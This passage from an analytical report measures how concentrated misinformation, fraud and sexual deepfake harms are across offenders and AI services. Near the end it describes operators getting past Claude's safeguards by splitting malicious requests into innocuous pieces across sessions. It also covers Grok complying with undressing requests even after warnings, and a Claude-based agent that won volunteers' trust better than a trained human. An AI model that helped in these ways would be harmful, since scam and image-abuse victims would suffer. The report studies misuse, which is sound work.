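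Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) reviewed the wider research in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* and concluded that exposure to false and inflammatory content is low on average and concentrated in a narrow fringe who often seek it out. In one study they cite, less than 1% of Americans consumed 85% of the vaccine-sceptical content, and in another, 6.3% of YouTube users accounted for 79.8% of exposure to extremist channels. They also warn against using shares to measure exposure, because fake news makes up more of what people share publicly than of what they read. On Facebook, 7.0% of clicks on links that people had publicly shared at least 100 times went to fake news sites, compared with 2.5% of clicks in representative data.

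False news can cause harm even when average exposure is low. Budak and colleagues think the risk of real-world harm is greatest among the heaviest consumers, and they cite research linking social media to hate crimes and civil unrest. A survey of 1,496 people could easily show no average change in attitudes and miss the one reader in 100,000 who turns violent. They want platforms to report exposure at the extremes as well as the average. If they are right, harm from false news has a heavy tail among readers as well as posters, and the readers in that tail need not follow the most prolific posters.

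Scientific American describes a "vigorous debate" among researchers about how serious the problem is, and points to a rival commentary in *Nature* which argues that misinformation is a bigger threat to democracy than people think. Most of the evidence comes from the United States and western Europe, and Budak and colleagues expect exposure to be higher elsewhere, partly because platforms spend less on moderation there. *Misinformed about misinformation* (2024) reports that platforms are ending data-sharing arrangements with researchers, particularly in the Global South, so better data may be slow to arrive.

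### Other platforms

Misinformation sharing looks much less concentrated on WhatsApp than on Twitter. In *A Hierarchical Network-Oriented Analysis of User Participation in Misinformation Spread on WhatsApp* (2021), between 15% and 27% of the people who posted in a given week shared misinformation, and those who did sent fewer than two such messages each on average. In the 2016 Twitter panel, only 6% of the people who shared political links shared any fake news over four months. The gap is wide, but the figures aren't exactly comparable, because the WhatsApp study counted misleading messages and the Twitter study counted links to unreliable publishers. When so many people each share a little misinformation, the number of users should predict the total fairly well.

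Bluesky, a smaller competitor of X, resembles Twitter more closely. Nogara, Samieyan Sahneh and colleagues (2025), in *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky*, collected its public activity for eight weeks around its opening to the public in February 2024. Ten accounts posted 62% of the links to low-credibility sites. Such links were rare, appearing in 0.08% of posts, and on an average day people shared high-credibility sites 125 times as often. On Twitter in 2020, 7% of the panel's political news came from fake news sites. The difference is partly due to a stricter definition, since Nogara and colleagues counted only sites that NewsGuard scored at 30 or below out of 100. A small minority of accounts posted most of the unreliable links on both platforms, although such links were far rarer on Bluesky.

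Bluesky also provides some evidence that the number of users predicts harm. When it opened to the public, daily active users rose nearly sixfold overnight and original posts rose more than fourfold. The proportion of posts with low-credibility links stayed roughly stable, so the number of such posts must have grown about as fast as posting overall. However, this evidence covers only one platform over two months, and the new users may have resembled the old ones.

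*Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) studied a social network of AI agents. Political propaganda was rare, and a minority of agents produced it. Most of it appeared in the larger communities, although some small political communities had far higher rates. A moderator could remove the most propaganda by starting with the large communities, but might find its most committed producers in the small ones. The agents are not people, however, and one operator can run several.

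### AI-generated posts

Much less research covers which human users spread AI-generated propaganda. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (2025) noted that there was little evidence even on how such material spreads. The closest equivalent to the supersharer studies is *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X* (2025), in which Chen, Ye and colleagues ran AI detectors over 24.7 million tweets about the US election from July to September 2024. They flagged 1.4% of the texts and 12% of the images as AI-generated. About 3% of the users who shared AI text posted 80% of it, and 10% of those who shared AI images posted 80% of them.

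Chen and colleagues conclude that AI content is less concentrated than fake news, citing the 0.1% figure from 2016. But that figure is a fraction of a whole panel, including people who shared no fake news, whereas their 3% is a fraction of the 170,980 users who shared AI text. That 3% is about 5,100 people, or 0.17% of the 3.1 million who posted about the election. Measured this way, AI text was about as concentrated as fake news had been. AI images were less concentrated, with the heaviest sharers making up about 2% of everyone who posted an image.

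Both figures depend on the detectors. The text detector did well in a test where half the tweets were AI-generated, but AI text was rare in the real data. If it wrongly flagged one human tweet in a hundred, most of the tweets it flagged would be human-written. The figures also include AI-generated content that is neither false nor harmful, so a cartoon of a candidate riding a lion counts the same as a forged photograph of ballot-stuffing.

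The older studies can't fill this gap because their data come from 2016 and 2020, before generative AI was widely used. AI would probably have done little for the supersharers of 2020, who hardly wrote anything and mostly retweeted. It could do more for people who write original posts, and more still for an operator who wants hundreds of accounts that don't repeat each other. A study that counted accounts would then understate how concentrated the propaganda was.

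All the heavy spreaders in these studies relied on a large platform for their audience. The median supersharer had 1,148 followers, but those followers had about 380,000 followers between them (counting some people more than once). Most exposure to the Russian accounts also came through retweets by ordinary users. The same posts on a forum with a few thousand members would have reached very few people, so the size of the platform where propaganda circulates limits the harm it can do. The deployment size of an AI system used to write propaganda is a much poorer guide to the possible audience, because a propagandist can use an uncensored model whose use no provider counts and still publish on a network with hundreds of millions of members.

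## Fraud losses and what records show about offenders

Baribi-Bartov and colleagues could trace most of a panel's fake news to 2,107 people because every post on Twitter carries the name of the account that made it. Fraud records are much less useful for identifying offenders. Victims can usually tell the authorities how much money they lost, how they paid and how the swindler first contacted them, but they often know the offender only by a false name. Two victims of the same gang will file separate complaints about what appear to be different people, and nobody may ever connect the complaints.

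Few fraud complaints lead to a case that would identify the offender. The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, told Congress in *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026) that people filed 3 million fraud reports in 2025 and reported $15.9 billion in losses. The agency brought 40 enforcement actions over fraud and related practices in its 2025 financial year. Many offenders are abroad, where collecting evidence can mean hiring local lawyers and asking a foreign court for help that it may refuse.

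Investigators therefore know far more about how losses vary between victims than about how many offenders caused them, and many small losses can come from a single offender. In a report on older consumers, the FTC (2025) describes its case against Restoro, a company that allegedly used false pop-up warnings to frighten people into paying for computer repairs. The agency sent out 736,375 refund payments totalling just over $25.5 million, or about $35 each. Someone who saw only the losses would find hundreds of thousands of minor harms and could not tell that one operation caused them all.

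### Losses per victim

Americans aged 60 and over who reported losing money to fraud in 2025 had a median loss of about $900. Losses of more than $100,000 made up 6% of their loss reports but 70% of the money lost, according to Money Talks News' *Scam Losses Topped $3 Billion for Americans 60 and Older* (2026), which summarises the FTC's latest figures. Rijo (2026), in *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress*, counts about 123,000 loss reports. With total losses of about $3 billion, the mean loss was roughly $24,000, or 27 times the median.

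The top-share formula gives a tail exponent of about 1.14 for these figures, close to the 80/20 pattern, but a single Pareto curve doesn't fit them well. In a Pareto distribution, the average of all losses above a threshold is the threshold multiplied by α/(α−1), so an exponent of 1.14 implies that losses above $100,000 average about $800,000. They actually averaged about $310,000, which corresponds to an exponent near 1.5. Extremely large losses are rarer than the top share suggests, probably because people can't lose much more than they own or can borrow.

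Losses in other fraud data are similarly uneven. The FTC received about a million reports of imposter scams, in which the swindler poses as a bank, a business or a government agency. Quartz (2026) reports that four in five of these involved no loss and that the median loss among the rest was $700, though some people lost more than $1 million. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center, puts the average loss at $20,699, including complainants who lost nothing. Phishing and spoofing accounted for 19% of complaints but 1% of losses, while investment fraud accounted for 7% of complaints and 41% of losses. About one in ten complaints involving cryptocurrency reported a loss above $100,000.

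Older Americans filed 1,136 reports of six-figure losses with the FTC in 2020 and 6,769 in 2025. The agency considers losses of this size the main reason total reported losses have risen.

None of this shows that a few offenders take most of the money. Victims differ in wealth, so the same pitch may get a swindler $300,000 from a retired homeowner and $500 from a student. Novak (2026) points out in *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting for Americans* that older people's higher losses are to be expected, since they hold much of the country's wealth.

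Even the concentration of losses across victims is uncertain, because most victims never complain. The FTC cites a study in which only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, and it estimates that the true cost of fraud to older adults in 2025 was between $13.3 billion and $119.5 billion. If one victim in twenty reports a loss, whatever its size, the total would be about $60 billion, and six-figure losses would still make up 70% of it. If everyone with a six-figure loss reports it but only one in twenty of the other victims do, the total would be about $20 billion, and the six-figure share would fall to 10%. Both totals are within the FTC's range. As Novak notes, the agency itself warns that underreporting of high losses is poorly understood.

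### Banks, campaigns and offenders

Computer scientists have measured the supply side of fraud without identifying anyone. Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011), in *Click Trajectories*, collected spam for three months and followed nearly a billion links to shops selling medicines, counterfeit luxury goods and pirated software. They placed more than 100 orders to see which banks processed the payments. Three banks handled payments for over 95% of the goods advertised in the spam.

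The finding shows that a very large number of spam messages depended on very few payment providers, which is useful to anyone trying to stop the trade. It doesn't show how many people sent the spam, because the banks only took the payments, and one bank may serve dozens of rival sellers. The 95% is also a share of advertising, and the shops that advertised the most may not have earned the most.

Oest, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Sunrise to Sunset*, came closer to measuring harm. Phishing pages that imitate a company often load images and other files from the company's real website, so the company's server records can show who visits the fake page. The researchers counted 4.8 million visitors to phishing pages in a year of these records from one heavily targeted company. The largest 10% of attacks drew 89% of these visitors. At least 7.4% of visitors gave up their login details and then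 suffered a fraudulent transaction.

That top share implies an exponent of about 1.05, nearly as low as the one for fake news on Twitter. But the figure describes attacks, and one gang can launch many. If the same people launched several of the largest attacks, concentration would be higher across offenders than across attacks. The method also misses phishing pages that copy every file and never contact the real site.

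Criminologists have better data on offenders, though mostly for other crimes. In *Ravenous wolves revisited* (2017), Martinez, Lee and colleagues combined studies of how unevenly people commit crime. The most active 10% of offenders committed about 41% of the offences. In studies of whole populations, which included people who had committed no crime, the top 10% accounted for about 66%. The 41% figure corresponds to an exponent of about 1.6, a much lighter tail than for the phishing attacks. One plausible reason is physical effort. A burglar can break into only so many houses in a night, whereas a fraudster can send a phishing message to another thousand people with little extra effort. If so, the figure for crime in general probably understates how concentrated online fraud is, but nobody has comparable records of fraudsters to confirm it.

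### Scam compounds

Americans reported losing $7.2 billion to cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025. The FBI attributes most of this fraud to organised groups in Southeast Asia that force trafficked people to carry it out. In October 2025, US prosecutors charged Chen Zhi, the chairman of the Cambodian conglomerate Prince Group, with conspiracy to commit wire fraud and money laundering. They alleged that the group ran at least ten forced-labour compounds and that two of its sites held 1,250 phones controlling 76,000 social media accounts. Prince Group has denied wrongdoing.

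Prosecutors also sought to confiscate 127,271 bitcoin, then worth about $15 billion, or more than three quarters of what Americans reported losing to all online crime in 2024. That sum doesn't measure what victims lost to the group, because most of it came from a rise in the bitcoin price. Chen had allegedly gathered the coins by about 2020, when they were worth less than $4 billion. According to the indictment, an associate boasted that the group made over $30 million a day in 2018, which would be about $11 billion a year, though criminals have reasons to exaggerate.

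*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) gives the best account of how such places work. It draws on interviews with 145 insiders: 115 low-level scammers, mostly trafficking survivors, and 30 team leaders, money launderers and other senior staff. The compounds specialise in romance-baiting, in which a scammer spends weeks winning someone's affection or friendship, then steers them towards a fake cryptocurrency investment. The researchers identified more than 500 suspected sites. If these had shared the $7.2 billion equally, each would have taken about $14 million from Americans in a year, so even then a few hundred sites would have caused a great deal of harm.

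In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% found targets and chatted with them using scripts. Once a victim trusted them, these workers had to hand the conversation to senior specialists, who extracted the money. Interviewees elsewhere described the same arrangement, but the percentage is for this division only. Victims may therefore talk to several people while believing they are talking to one, which makes their complaints even less useful for counting offenders.

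From late 2024 the researchers also asked about AI. All 34 people they interviewed from then on reported using ChatGPT every day, and 30 said they reached it through VPNs, which disguise a user's location. They mainly used it to polish messages, translate them and draft replies from the chat history. Their bosses told them to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance. These offenders had chosen the most popular chatbot in the world, which counts against the idea that serious offenders gather on small services. But even a hundred thousand of them would make up only 0.01% of ChatGPT's billion weekly users.

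Gressel and colleagues then tested whether an AI agent could take over the trust-building. They told volunteers they would chat with two people on WhatsApp for seven days, at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was actually an agent running mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with software that added typing delays and small mistakes. The other was a university employee with six hours of training in scammers' methods. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, a stand-in for a fake investment platform.

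Of the 22 people who finished, ten (46%) installed the AI's app and four (18%) installed the human's. Volunteers also trusted the AI more overall (p = 0.007), and most sent it at least 70% of their messages. One described the conversations as "almost addictive".

The sample is very small, and ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out. The difference in compliance could be chance, depending on how many volunteers installed both apps. If all four who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, an exact test gives p = 0.03, but if none of them did, p = 0.18. The two partners also recommended different apps. A more serious problem is that the human partners were beginners, while real scammers have months of practice and face violence if they miss their targets. The experiment shows that a model from early 2025 could keep up a false friendship for a week, but it is weak evidence that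 AI does this better than a professional. Newer models may well do better.

Insiders said that trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for AI by the message, and none of them described a scam run entirely without people. If AI becomes cheaper than forced labour, a division of 300 people could replace about 260 chat workers with one program. Fewer people would then use AI for fraud, but the number of victims might rise.

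### Arup and AI-related complaints

The best-known AI fraud hit the British engineering firm Arup in early 2024. According to Hong Kong police, an employee received a message, apparently from the company's chief financial officer in Britain, about a secret transaction. The employee suspected phishing but was reassured by a video call with deepfakes of the officer and several colleagues, and made 15 transfers worth about $25 million. That is almost exactly what the FTC refunded to hundreds of thousands of Restoro customers.

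Cases like Arup's are a small part of reported AI-related fraud. The FBI counted 22,364 AI-related complaints for 2025, with losses of $893 million. Only 135 concerned business email compromise, in which criminals impersonate executives or suppliers to obtain payments, and those losses came to $30 million. Arup's loss equaled five sixths of that amount. Investment scams made up 71% of AI-related losses, so the typical large AI fraud is more like the compounds' long text conversations than a fake video meeting.

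| Type of fraud | AI-related complaints | Average loss, AI-related | Average loss, all complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | $145,000 | $118,000 |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $224,000 | $123,000 |
| Technical support | 574 | $34,000 | $45,000 |
| Romance and confidence | 626 | $30,000 | $40,000 |
| All types | 22,364 | $40,000 | $21,000 |

These averages, calculated from the FBI totals, do not show that AI makes frauds bigger. The average for all AI-related complaints is about twice the general average, but much of the gap exists because more of them involve investment scams, which are expensive with or without AI. For technical support and romance scams, the AI-related average is lower. Victims also have to notice the AI before they can report it, and the FBI thinks many do not, since complaints that mention AI cover only $632 million of more than $8 billion in investment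 losses. Reported cases probably over-represent fake voices and faces, because a deepfake is easy to label once discovered, while a victim may never learn that a chatbot polished the messages.

### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. That equals 30% of all losses reported to the FBI in 2025, or the losses from about 300,000 average complaints, and is seven times that year's AI-related losses. An estimate of annual losses made in September would have been far too low by November, no matter how many ordinary complaints it was based on.

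The FBI blamed North Korea for the Binance theft (The Record, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, 2026). Investigators can devote far more effort to a theft of this size than to a $900 loss, so they will tend to identify large offenders. A list of known offenders would therefore exaggerate the share of fraud that large offenders commit.

People disagree about how much AI contributed to the theft. Futurism's account of Binance's own investigation describes months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. The security executive Ori Segal argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that this tool, which belonged to Binance, was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. His view seems persuasive for the interviews, since criminals have long used false identities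 to get inside companies. But the theft might have failed without access to the tool, even if most of the work didn't involve it, so attributing none of the $6.3 billion to AI would be as unjustified as attributing all of it. On either view, the number of people who use an AI system would not have helped predict the loss, because the attackers took over a tool that Binance was already running.

### Cheap tools and small offenders

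AI could also make fraud less concentrated. Skills that once required a gang, such as writing fluent English or imitating a voice, are now available to anyone with a phone. Other parts of the business are also cheap. A trafficking survivor told Gressel and colleagues that a copy of a fake trading website, with its source code, cost a little over $200, and the identity documents for a false social media profile cost $70 to $100. A lone swindler could buy both for less than the median loss of one older victim. If many people did so, more offenders would share in causing the harm, and the number of people using AI would predict it better.

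The figures published in 2026 give this idea only limited support. Phishing and spoofing complaints to the FBI from people aged 60 and over doubled in 2025, from 23,252 to 48,064, and phishing is an obvious starting point for a beginner. But existing gangs could produce the same increase by sending more messages. Total losses in this age group rose by 59% and total complaints by 37%, so the average loss grew. More amateurs might be expected to lower the average, unless AI lets them take large sums too. The FBI's comparison with earlier years has no figures for AI-related complaints before 2025, so it can't show whether AI-related fraud is becoming more or less concentrated.

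Ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay, is a rare case where investigators can learn something about the offender from the records, because they can often recognise the program. The FBI identified 63 new variants in 2025, which suggests that it is easy for newcomers to start. Even so, ten variants accounted for 57% of reported incidents and half of reported losses. Counting variants is an imperfect way to count offenders, since developers often rent their programs to other criminals. The ten variants could belong to ten gangs or be shared by several hundred customers.

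## Measurements of who makes sexual deepfakes

A sexual deepfake is an AI-generated image or video that shows a real person naked or in a sexual situation without their consent. People who make sexual deepfakes are easier to study than fraudsters because many publish their work, sometimes under one name for months. The best evidence comes from a website where people share image models, two boards on the anonymous forum 4chan, and Grok's public account on X. On the website and the boards, a small core of users accounts for a noticeable share of the activity. On X, thousands of people using an easy tool made far more images in 11 days than researchers found on either board over a longer period.

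### How people make them

Most producers start with a base model, a general image or video generator that anyone can download, such as Stable Diffusion or Flux. The model runs on the producer's own computer, so no company sees the requests or can refuse them. Base models are poor at reproducing a particular person, so users add a small file called a LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Training a LoRA adjusts only a few small matrices added to the base model's layers. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found guides that promise a working file from 20 photographs of the person and about 15 minutes of computing. Anyone who downloads the file can then make any number of pictures of that person.

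People without these skills can pay a "nudify" service, which returns an undressed version of an uploaded photograph, sometimes for as little as $0.06. They can also post the photograph on a forum and ask someone else to do it. In *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) map eleven kinds of technology that support this abuse, including app stores, search engines and payment processors. They point out that several US states have made creating such images a crime but have not clearly defined who counts as the creator. Anyone measuring concentration has the same difficulty. If a thousand people download one LoRA file and each make a picture with it, a researcher could count the one person who made the tool or the thousand who made pictures.

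### Model files

Hawkins and colleagues counted the people who make deepfake tools, using data on every model tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models, from its launch in November 2022 to the end of 2024. They found 34,439 models from 2,804 uploaders, with a combined 14.9 million downloads. One person had uploaded 975 models, or 2.8% of the total. About half of the uploaders (1,397) had uploaded only one model each, and together they supplied about 4% of the total.

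Downloads were less concentrated than this might suggest. The 100 most popular models, 0.3% of the total, received about 1.4 million downloads, just under 10% of all downloads. An uploader with many popular models could account for a larger share, but Hawkins and colleagues do not give downloads by uploader.

These figures describe the supply of models that depict real people, and some downloaders may never have made a sexual image. Only 14.5% of the models were tagged "sexy" and 0.2% "nude", but Civitai banned sexual images of real people, so uploaders had a reason to hide what a model was for. In a closer check of 2,083 deepfake models on Civitai and a rival site, 96% depicted women. Civitai removed models of real people in May 2025, so the study describes a supply that has since moved elsewhere.

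### Producers on 4chan

Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, counted finished images and videos. For 41 days, from January 27 to March 8, 2026, they collected archived threads from 4chan's Adult Requests board. They ran the images through software that detects nudity and AI generation. They checked 200 videos by hand and found that over 98% were AI-generated sexual content, so they counted all 8,203 videos. The total was 24,105 images and videos.

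The most prolific producer posted 780 items, about 3% of the total, at 19 a day. Cui and colleagues define a core of 61 "active providers", people who used a name and posted at least five items. This core posted 20.7% of all items on the board. Its ten busiest members posted about 65% of that share, or 13.5% of all items. For comparison, on Bluesky ten accounts posted 62% of the links to low-credibility sites.

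But 91% of posts on the board carried no name, so the number of people who made the other 79% of items is unknown. The 61 could have made nearly everything by often posting anonymously as well, or more than 19,000 other people could have made one of the remaining items each. The 780 is also a minimum, and someone who always posted anonymously may have made more.

The core probably has influence beyond the images it makes. Active providers started the five threads that attracted the most requests, and 17 of the 61 gave other users practical advice on making images. Some set rules for requests, such as accepting only requests for images of people the requester knew in real life, or asked for the woman's name and her relationship to the requester. Cui and colleagues found that requests peaked when the top producer opened new threads, and conclude that this producer drove demand. That may be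 partly true, but a new thread also gives people who already wanted an image somewhere to ask for it.

*It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) analysed the text of 282,154 posts from June to November 2025 in a long-running discussion on another 4chan board. More than 95% of the posts were anonymous. Everything the study reports about individuals comes from the 391 people who used names, who wrote 12,069 posts.

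Among the named users, the ten most active wrote 66% of all named posts and 61 of the 100 posts that drew the most replies and other reactions. If reactions had fallen on named posts at random, the ten would have had about 66 of the top 100. They stood out because they posted so much, and a typical post of theirs was no more likely to reach the top 100 than another named user's. They wrote less than 3% of all posts in the discussion.

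Medeiros and colleagues also looked at how people become producers. Of the 172 named users who posted generated content, 71 had first appeared in another role, usually chatting. Forty of those 71 (56.3%) had previously interacted with an "educator", someone who shares guides or helps with technical problems. One user asked for a guide to training a LoRA, received a link, and later posted a first image. Teaching plainly helped in cases like this, but the 56.3% can't show how much difference it made, because the study doesn't report how many people who never became producers had also talked to educators. The most talkative users would tend to meet educators whether or not they learned anything from them.

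The success rates for requests in the two 4chan studies differ widely. Medeiros and colleagues found that 0.4% of requests for images received one in reply, whereas Cui and colleagues found a matching image for 22.6% of requests. The studies covered different boards, and Medeiros and colleagues looked for direct replies, while Cui and colleagues used face recognition to search the whole thread for the person in the request. On either figure, most people who asked for a deepfake didn't get one. A shortage of willing producers limited the harm, and an easy tool would remove that limit.

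Nudify services are such a tool. Medeiros and colleagues found 1,021 Reddit users who shared referral links to these services, typically to earn free credits. They posted links an average of only 2.4 times each, and those who posted most often weren't the ones who got the most replies. These findings don't show how images are distributed among a service's customers, because the services don't publish their records.

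### Grok's three million images

The strongest evidence that the number of users can matter comes from Grok. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimates that Grok produced three million sexualised images in the 11 days from December 29, 2025, to January 8, 2026. Grok produced about 4.6 million images in total on X in that period, according to the Center's table, reproduced in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

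The Center scaled its estimate up from a sample of 20,000, so the sampling error is only about 30,000 either way. Its definition affects the total more. Conger and colleagues explain that the Center counted anyone in a sexual position, in underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. Some of these people had consented. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* notes that adult performers were asking Grok to undress their own photographs to attract attention. But even if only one image in ten was non-consensual, Grok would have posted 300,000 non-consensual images in 11 days, about twelve times as many as Cui and colleagues found on the Adult Requests board in 41 days.

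The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026) suggests that one of the much lower estimates, Genevieve Oh's 6,700 images, was an hourly rate rather than a 24-hour total. At that rate, Grok would have posted about 161,000 images a day, fairly close to the New York Times average of 200,000.

The best data on how many people were responsible come from *Grok Unleashed*, a report by Bouchaud (2026) for the European research group AI Forensics. Bouchaud collected 20,000 images that Grok posted between December 25 and January 1 and found that 8,500 users had requested them, an average of 2.4 images each. About half the images showed people in minimal clothing. The 8,500 users include people who made other kinds of requests, and Bouchaud doesn't report how many requested sexualised images.

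These numbers still rule out the possibility that a few dozen people requested nearly everything Bouchaud collected. The top 0.3% of requesters would be about 25 people. Each of the other 8,475 requested at least one image, so the top 25 can have requested at most 58% of the total, and probably far less. This limit isn't directly comparable to the supersharer figure, which covers a whole panel.

The average of 2.4 is harder to interpret. The collection was incomplete, so these users probably requested more images than it contains, while people who asked for only one were likely missing altogether. Some users were certainly prolific. *Grok'd*, an analysis by the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), examined 1,625 requests for abusive images from a single hour on January 7 and attributes "substantive proportions" of the abuse to prolific posters. It gives no percentage, and CIR found the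 requests by searching for keywords, which would over-represent people who pasted the same prompt repeatedly.

The top producer on 4chan's Adult Requests board would have made about 209 items in 11 days. At that rate, it would have taken more than 14,000 people to make Grok's three million images in the same period. Making images with Grok did not require dedicated producers, because a user could get one by typing a short reply under somebody's photograph.

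### Restrictions on Grok

X limited the feature to paying subscribers on January 8 or 9. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that verified users accounted for 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. On January 13 and 14, less than 10% of the images showed people in minimal clothing, down from about half. X then announced that it had blocked all users, including subscribers, from editing images to put real people in revealing clothing, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026).

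X had thus reduced both the number of users and the harm per user. If verified users had kept making images at their old rate, the paywall alone would have cut output by 78%. The fall in the proportion of images showing minimal clothing would then have removed about four fifths of the remaining sexualised images, leaving roughly 4% of the original number. This rough calculation suggests that access limits and safeguards each made a large difference, though some people may have subscribed to keep using the feature and others may have lost interest.

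The restrictions didn't cover Grok's own app and website. In a Reuters test, the chatbot kept making such pictures even after reporters warned it that the subjects would be humiliated, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. Months later, WIRED found sexualised deepfakes of famous women on Grok's website, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. Abuse that stays in a private chat reaches far fewer people than a picture posted under a woman's own photograph, but nobody outside the company can count it. Vergnolle (2026) notes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that the European Commission was still investigating Grok when an EU ban on nudification tools took effect in December 2026.

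### Other large image generators

ChatGPT had far more users than Grok and could also edit photographs, but it produced no comparable wave of images. CIR describes ChatGPT and Google's image generator Nano Banana as "far less visibly abused at scale" and credits basic safeguards such as filtering prompts. Even so, a WIRED investigation cited by Ding and colleagues found that people had used ChatGPT and Google's Gemini to strip women in photographs down to bikinis.

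ChatGPT and Gemini normally show a picture only to the person who asked for it, while Grok's account published every result. Researchers can't count private images on all three services, so comparing only publicly visible images is unfair. Still, the services' safeguards seem to differ greatly, since Grok complied with simple requests, whereas at least some requests to its competitors failed.

If so, ranking these services by number of users would have given the wrong order of harm in January 2026, since the most popular chatbot did not cause the most known harm. But Grok could not have caused so much harm without many people having easy access to it. A nudify website with the same weak safeguards and 10,000 visitors could have produced three million images in 11 days only if each visitor made 300 on average. A regulator who knew only the number of users, or only the strength of the safeguards,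 could have badly misjudged Grok's harm.

Committed producers sometimes use mainstream services as well as obscure ones. Grok accounted for 12.9% of all mentions of models in the 4chan discussion that Medeiros and colleagues studied, slightly more than Stable Diffusion.

### From celebrities to private people

Early sexual deepfakes mostly showed famous women, partly because the software needed many photographs of its target. Newer tools can work from one photograph. Cui and colleagues found that 55.8% of the items on the Adult Requests board, and 75% of the requests, showed people who were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% of items in earlier research.

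The change is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Earlier studies covered places that favoured famous targets, including the now-closed forum MrDeepFakes, which allowed only celebrities. The software that Cui and colleagues used to recognise celebrities was right in 88% of test cases, so if most of its errors were celebrities it failed to recognise, private people might not be a majority of the items. In the discussion that Medeiros and colleagues studied, 6,098 posts requested celebrities and only 190 requested private individuals. The typical target therefore depends heavily on the community. On X, though, the pattern resembled the Adult Requests board, and Bouchaud found recognisable public figures in only 6% of Grok's images.

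When the targets are private people, the number of images is a poor guide to the number of victims. Items on the Adult Requests board showed about 2,700 different celebrities, and the ten most popular accounted for 16% of the celebrity material, or roughly 170 items each. Private people typically appeared in only a few items. If one producer makes 780 pictures of ten actresses, and 780 students each make one picture of a different classmate, the producer accounts for half of the images but about 1% of the victims.

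The harm to each victim may also differ. Another picture of an actress who already appears in hundreds probably distresses her less than a first picture distresses a student, especially if the student's classmates see it. But pictures of celebrities spread more widely. Cui and colleagues found one celebrity in 38 threads, while pictures of private people rarely appeared outside the thread where they were first posted. Nobody has measured suffering well enough to compare these effects, but a top producer's 3% of images could easily account for a much smaller share of the suffering.

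For this kind of abuse, the number of people with easy access to a tool that doesn't refuse probably predicts the number of victims better than the output of the busiest producers does, though a single case can still account for many victims. Medeiros and colleagues cite reports that students at nearly 90 schools in 28 countries have used AI to make sexual images of classmates since 2023, with at least 600 identified victims. That is an average of about seven per school, but one case in North America involved more than 60 alleged victims.

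## Case reports from AI companies

Only the company that runs an AI system can count what people do in private chats with it. Anthropic and OpenAI use their records to investigate misuse, and they publish some of the cases. In the about 20 months up to October 2025, OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks (OpenAI, 2025).

Some investigations begin when the company's own software detects a suspicious pattern, and others begin with a tip. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after researchers at the project All Eyes on Wagner contacted it, and a Kenyan one after OpenAI warned that banned users had returned. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian group that ran investment and romance scams, which OpenAI investigated after a lead from WhatsApp. Investigators then try to link the accounts and search the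 open internet for what the operators published. They also ban the accounts and share identifying details with other companies.

Anthropic often sees an influence campaign while its operators are still building it, but it relies on public posts and other companies' data to learn what happens to the material after it leaves Claude. Tips also tend to concern operations that somebody is already watching, so reports are less likely to include a careful fraudster whom nobody has noticed.

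### The dating apps

The studio that deceived at least 25,000 people in two weeks ran more than 20 dating apps. Anthropic counted more than 4,700 AI personas and about 2.36 million messages on the apps, or at most 94 messages per person contacted. Scam compounds use trafficked workers to send such messages by hand. If the personas sent half of the messages, replacing them would have taken about 60 people, each typing a message every 30 seconds for 12 hours a day.

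Each exchange looked like ordinary role-play. Claude received a character to play and a flirtatious message to answer, as it might from a companion app whose customers know they are talking to a machine. These customers didn't know, which made it fraud, but a single exchange might not reveal that. To recognise the fraud, an investigator has to look at the apps themselves or notice that one studio is running thousands of supposed singles.

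Other operators made their requests look harmless. An Iranian malware developer at first asked Claude for malware openly, and Claude refused nine out of ten of the plainly malicious requests. The safeguards worked less reliably when the developer split the job into small pieces that resembled normal web development. A weapons group in Yemen also split its work across sessions so that no single session revealed the purpose. A filter that checks one message at a time will probably do worst against well-organised operators, who may also do the most harm.

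### One operator, many accounts

Some operators in Anthropic's report used thousands of accounts, while others used one account or none of their own. The Moonshot figures in this table come from The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*.

| Operation | Who ran it | Accounts on Claude | Recorded activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | One person | 29 | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 invented stories |
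| Fake local news sites | One French advertising agency | 1 | At least 8,913 articles on about 70 sites |
| Break-ins at political organisations | One activist | None of his or her own (stolen access keys) | 42 targets |
| Relaying customers' requests to Claude | Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer | 5,380 in ten days | Almost 300,000 requests |
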